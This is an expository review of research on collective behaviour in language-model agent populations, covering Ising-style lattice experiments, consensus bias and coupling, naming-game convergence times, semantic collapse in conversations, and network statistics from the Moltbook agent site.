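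In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) ran this test on three small open models. Each site of a square lattice held a copy of the same model in the state "yes" or "no", and the edges wrapped round so that every site had four neighbours. At each step, the program picked a site at random, told the model there its neighbours' states and asked, "What state would you like to have?" The model had no memory, and its one-word reply became its new state.

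The control parameter was the *sampling temperature*, which sets how randomly a language model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word. Half of the runs swapped "yes" and "no" throughout to offset any preference for one label.

For every model, the susceptibility peaked at some temperature. The exponent γ/ν describes how fast that peak grows with the lattice width L.

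| Model | Widths in the fit | γ/ν | Known case with a similar value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 to 24 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | Every unit responds to the average (1) |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 to 24 | 1.75 ± 0.13 | Two-dimensional Ising class (1.75) |
| Mistral 7B | 10 to 30 | 2.01 ± 0.04 | Fluctuations scale with volume (2) |

The three models have different exponents, so they do not share a universality class. Phi-4-mini's exponent matches the Ising value exactly, but its agents' replies show that this is a coincidence. Mistral lattices went up to a width of 35, but the fit only uses widths up to 30.

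### Shared bias in place of a critical point

De Nobili recorded each reply and fitted the rule

log-odds of choosing +1 = 2(h + Jk),

where k is the sum of the four neighbours' states, h is the shared bias and J is the coupling to neighbours. An Ising lattice follows this rule exactly, and its critical point lies at h = 0 and J = 0.441.

At the lowest temperature, Llama had a bias of about 2.8 and a coupling of about 0.35. If all four of an agent's neighbours hold the label it disfavours, k is −4 and the log-odds are 2(2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still picks its preferred label 94 per cent of the time. Without the bias, the agent would match those four neighbours 94 per cent of the time at the same coupling. Llama agents therefore respond to their neighbours, but the bias nearly always outweighs the response. Even an unbiased Ising lattice would not order at this coupling, and its correlation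 length would be less than three sites.

An Ising lattice with a bias changes gradually, without a phase transition. Raising the sampling temperature weakens both the bias and the coupling, so the lattice never passes through the critical point. Reaching that point requires tuning two quantities, as in a fluid.

Phi-4-mini had almost no coupling at any temperature. Its bias fell from about 2.7 to nearly zero over a narrow range of temperatures, and De Nobili attributes the Ising-like exponent to this fall. Uncoupled agents cannot develop the long-range correlations that produce the exponent of 1.75 in the Ising model. The fall in bias does not fully explain the exponent, however, because if the agents were independent, the variance of their average state would shrink as 1/N and the peak would have the same height on every lattice. Something must have made agents in the same run vary together,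 perhaps slow drift or differences between the few runs at each setting.

The volume scaling in Mistral probably comes from how De Nobili combined the runs. Near the peak, on a lattice 20 sites wide, the average state was about 1.0 with the original labels and −0.5 with the swapped ones. Pooling two groups whose average states differ in magnitude by 0.5 adds a variance of 0.0625, whatever the lattice size. On a lattice 35 sites wide at a temperature of 1.2, this variance alone gives a susceptibility of 0.0625 × 1,225/1.2, or 64, compared with a measured peak of about 80. Swapping the labels should only reverse the sign of the average state, however strong the bias is, so the difference in magnitude suggests that some runs had not settled.

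De Nobili calls the agreement in these lattices "consensus by shared preference". When copies of one model agree because of a common bias, their agreement is no more informative than asking one copy many times. He proposes trusting a consensus only if h/J is about 1 or less, and for Llama it is 8. A low ratio is not enough, though, because agents that copy one another also add little independent evidence.

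The lattice widths in the study span only a factor of about three, and odd and even widths gave different exponents. The study also used one minimal prompt, and in preliminary tests other prompts greatly changed the balance between bias and coupling. The labels probably matter too, since the experiments on majority force found strong influence with neutral letters. The results show that these three models do not reach a critical point when asked this question, but other models or prompts might.

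### Coupling depends on the setting

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured coupling on a continuous scale. Each agent held an opinion between 0 and 100, and Yang varied one neighbour's opinion to see how far the agent's answer moved. For each point the neighbour's opinion changed, the answer moved by between 0.15 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An impersonal number had nearly the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, so this influence is not specifically social.

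These values wrongly ranked the models by how closely their groups would agree when Yang let groups of six agents debate in free text. DeepSeek agents had the strongest coupling to a single neighbour, but their groups stayed divided. Groups of Claude or GPT-5.5, whose agents had the weakest coupling, nearly agreed, with final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points compared with 59 to 76 for the other three models. An agent's response to a whole group arguing in free text was a better predictor. This response was about 0.2 for Claude and GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the others, and it correlated at −0.70 with the final spread across 16 models. Forecasters should therefore measure coupling in the kind of interaction they want to predict.

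Yang also tested for shared bias by starting groups from different average opinions. Suppose that each agent gives weight g to the group's average, weight q to the answer p that the model would give on its own, and the remaining weight to its own starting opinion. If the group starts at an average of a, it settles at

(1 − κ)a + κp, where κ = q/(1 − g).

Influence between agents thus amplifies a shared bias. With q = 0.1, the model's own answer counts for 12 per cent of the result when g is 0.15, but 50 per cent when g is 0.8.

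On debatable subjects such as remote work, groups settled close to their starting average. On factual questions, the result depended on the model. Asked how much of the Earth is covered by water, Qwen groups ended at 71 per cent whether they started at 15 or 90, while DeepSeek groups stayed near their starting average. The final agreement can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to vary the starting average to tell whether it determined the result.

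### Convergence times in naming games

A population's universality class might also show in how long it takes to agree. In the original naming game, the number of encounters needed for consensus among N agents grows as N^(3/2). *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with 50 to 150 agents in which a query to a language model replaces the listener's memory check. The prompt lists the words the listener knows and asks whether to add the speaker's word. A "yes" counts as a match, a "no" counts as an unknown word, and the rest of the game stays the same.

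| Model | Exponent, averaged over sampling temperatures |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.61 ± 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.28 ± 0.13 |
| Phi-3 14B | 1.59 ± 0.47 |

For Llama, the exponent rose from about 1.3 at low temperatures to 2.0 at the highest. De Nobili and colleagues cannot tell whether this is a change of universality class or a slow approach to 1.5 in larger groups. The group sizes cover only a threefold range, over which the time to consensus grows 5.2-fold for an exponent of 1.5 and 5.9-fold for 1.61. Mistral's agents follow the original rule almost exactly but have an exponent of 1.28 rather than 1.5, which suggests how large the error could be. Running the original game at the same sizes would show how much of that gap comes from small groups.

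The Phi-3 exponent is a lower bound, because some groups did not agree before the simulation ended. (The paper's abstract states that consensus was always reached, but its results describe groups of 150 at the lowest temperature that never got there.)

Two measured rates explain much of the difference between models: the chance a that a listener accepts a word it already knows, and the chance c that it accepts an unfamiliar one. In a large population with only two words left, De Nobili and colleagues show that one word's lead u over the other follows

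du/dt = (z/2)(3a − 2c − 1)u,

where z is the share of agents that know both words. The lead grows only if 3a − 2c is greater than 1. Mistral has a close to 1 and c close to 0, so it is far above the threshold at every temperature, and temperature hardly affects how fast it agrees. For Llama at the highest temperature, a is about 0.55 and c starts near 0.50. That gives 0.65, so the population makes no progress towards agreement until c falls.

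The formula works less well for Phi-3. At the highest temperature, a is about 0.30, which gives 0.9, yet the groups still agreed. Because they were so small, they may have agreed by chance despite being below the threshold. At the lowest temperature, a is 0.75, well above the threshold, but agents collected more than 30 words each and became stuck, which the formula cannot predict because it covers only two words.

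### Agents that choose their own noise

Sampling temperature may not work as a control parameter for newer models. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The prompt told each model that it was an Ising unit with four neighbours, and gave their states and a temperature. At a stated temperature of 2.27, close to the critical point, a unit with three neighbours at +1 and one at −1 should choose −1 about 15 per cent of the time. All four models always returned the more probable state, at every stated temperature from 0.5 to 10, although two of them calculated the correct probability in their reasoning. They followed the Ising rule only when an outside program gave them a random number. Wang reports that raising the sampling temperature changed the wording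 of answers but not how often a model chose the less favourable option.

A population of such agents behaves as if at zero temperature and can get stuck. Wang studied this on a triangular lattice where each agent takes one of three roles and each neighbour in the same role counts as a conflict. Suppose three of an agent's six neighbours hold one role, two hold another, and one holds the same role as the agent. The agent has one conflict, and switching roles would give it two or three. If every conflicted agent is in a similar position, no single switch reduces the number of conflicts, even though an arrangement without conflicts exists.

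Wang then offered the agents a die whose weights they could set themselves, without telling them when to use it. Claude Opus 5.5 left its role on a roll of the die in 21 of 96 queries. DeepSeek did so in 4 of 2,096, and the other two models never did. Claude's average weights were 0.74 for staying, 0.26 for one extra conflict and 0.003 for two. The first two weights correspond to a temperature of about 1, but at that temperature the third would be about 0.09, so no single temperature describes the behaviour.

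On a lattice of 81 agents, Claude reached a conflict-free arrangement after 22 rounds from one starting state and 34 from another. From the first state, the other models were stuck with 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. A simple rule based on two rates measured on single agents had given Claude a 94 per cent chance of success within 40 rounds and the others at most 8 per cent. This supports predicting a population's behaviour from measurements on individuals, although two successes out of two would happen a quarter of the time even if the true chance were one half. Wang did not vary the lattice's size or any control parameter, so the experiment cannot show a phase transition, and he does not claim that it does.

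Claude agents never rolled the die when they had no conflict, so once the population reached an arrangement with no conflicts, it could not leave it. Such a state is absorbing, as in directed percolation. But the directed percolation conjecture applies to systems with a single absorbing state, and this lattice has six, one for each way of assigning three roles to its three sublattices.

### Detailed balance in one agent and in many

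An absorbing state breaks detailed balance. This seems to conflict with *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which reports evidence that transitions generated by language models tend to satisfy detailed balance. However, the study used a single agent that repeatedly transforms its own output. In one task, the model receives a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and must produce another such word. Under detailed balance, going round any loop of three words is equally probable in either direction. This held within measurement error for 140 loops generated by GPT-5 Nano. But the test included only loops in which the model made every transition both ways, so it left out one-way transitions, which would be the clearest violations.

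In a second task, the agent proposed mathematical formulas to fit data. Song and colleagues gave each formula a score and found that differences in score had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured ratios of forward to backward transitions. This suggests that a single quantity can summarize much of one agent's behaviour, but it does not determine how a population behaves.

On a lattice like De Nobili's, if an agent's reply depends only on k, the population satisfies detailed balance exactly when the log-odds rise linearly with k, because only then do two neighbours affect each other equally, whatever the other agents do. The recorded replies could be used to check this. A nonlinear relationship would not rule out the Ising class, because the majority-voter model appears to belong to it without detailed balance. Shared bias is a more serious obstacle because it removes the symmetry between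 the two states.

### Conversations that narrow

Open-ended conversation allows far more than two states, but it too may have a simple large-scale pattern. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk without a set topic for 1,000 rounds. They tracked meaning by converting the text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for passages that mean similar things. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their conversation stayed close to where it began. Human discussions of matched topics on Reddit covered a wider range of meanings. None of 13 kinds of intervention, including mixing different models and training for diversity, reliably widened the agents' range.

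When Kong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew 36-fold, but its measured semantic diversity within a run fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Whether a higher temperature makes a population more or less ordered therefore depends on the measure used. A single model that kept reading its own output slowed down in a similar way, so interaction between agents may not cause the slowdown. As on De Nobili's lattices, what looks like a collective effect may mostly reflect a tendency that every copy of the model has.

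### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides data on agents outside the laboratory. Many different people configured the agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed about 4.2 million posts by some 185,000 active agents from the site's first eight months.

| Quantity | Moltbook | Human platforms |
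|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent for comments per post | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| Proportional growth in comments at age t | t^(−1.23) | About t^(−1) (Twitter) |
| Upvotes on a post with n comments | n^0.79 | About n (Reddit) |
| Direct replies to a post with n comments | n^1.03 | About n (Reddit) |

The similarities are real, but they are weak evidence of shared dynamics, as are the power laws of cities and firms. A lognormal curve fits the number of comments better than a power law over the full period, and a clean power law appeared only in the launch phase. Moltbook also copies Reddit's design, so similar ranking of posts could produce similar patterns of attention whoever is reading. The clearest difference is that a discussion ten times larger gets about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook but ten times as many on Reddit.

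The discussions also provide a direct test of one universality class, critical branching, in which each comment attracts one reply on average. The depth and width of a discussion with n comments should then both grow as √n, and their product as n. The product on Moltbook is roughly proportional to n, but De Marzo and colleagues found that depth grew as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1. A discussion with four times as many comments is therefore only about 15 per cent deeper instead of twice as deep, which rules out critical branching.

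The reply network also differs from human networks. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, examined 17,417 accounts a few days after Moltbook launched. The number of links was about what would be expected for a human network of that size, but agents seldom replied to those that had replied to them, and a tenth of the accounts received nearly half of all incoming links. Hou and Ji conclude that the volume of interaction grows with network size as it does among humans, but a single snapshot of one network cannot show how the volume grows.

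It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from AI. Agents on the site normally wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) measured this irregularity for 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, dividing the standard deviation of the time between posts by the mean. By this measure, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous (a ratio below 0.5), 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced (above 1), and the rest were unclear. After a shutdown that required owners to reconnect their agents, irregular accounts returned first, which supports the method.

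The exact shares are less certain. An agent that wakes on schedule but has a one-half chance of posting each time has a ratio of 0.71, so it would not count as autonomous. The 44-hour shutdown can also distort the ratio. An otherwise regular agent with nine four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap has a ratio of 1.5, and would count as human-influenced unless the calculation removed the long gap. Even so, Li found that none of six widely reported episodes, such as the founding of a religion, began with a clearly autonomous account. Statistics from Moltbook therefore describe a mixture of agents and people, at least in its early weeks.

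### Two readings of the evidence

None of these studies shows that a language-model population belongs to a known universality class. The lattice exponents differ between models and come from populations dominated by bias, the naming games are too small to identify a class, and the Moltbook data rule out the one class that De Marzo and colleagues tested directly. Statistical physics can still be useful despite the variation between agents, because a coarse description does not require a universality class, and several of the experiments support such a description. Two response rates predicted which of Wang's lattices would reach order, two others explained most of the naming games, and coupling measured in groups predicted which debates would converge. The quantities that mattered were shared bias, coupling and what each agent could see, though their values changed with the model, the prompt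 and the form of interaction.

A better test for a universality class would not need many more queries, because De Nobili's agents have no memory and see only the states of their four neighbours. There are just 16 possible lists of those states, and measuring the chance of a "yes" for each list would take a few thousand queries at each temperature. An ordinary program could then simulate lattices of any size. By comparison, De Nobili used about a billion queries, and the same procedure on a lattice ten times wider would need 10,000 times as many. One would first look for labels or a prompt that brings the bias close to zero, then vary the coupling around 0.44 and measure 1/ν as well as γ/ν. Some language models might well be in the Ising class under those conditions.
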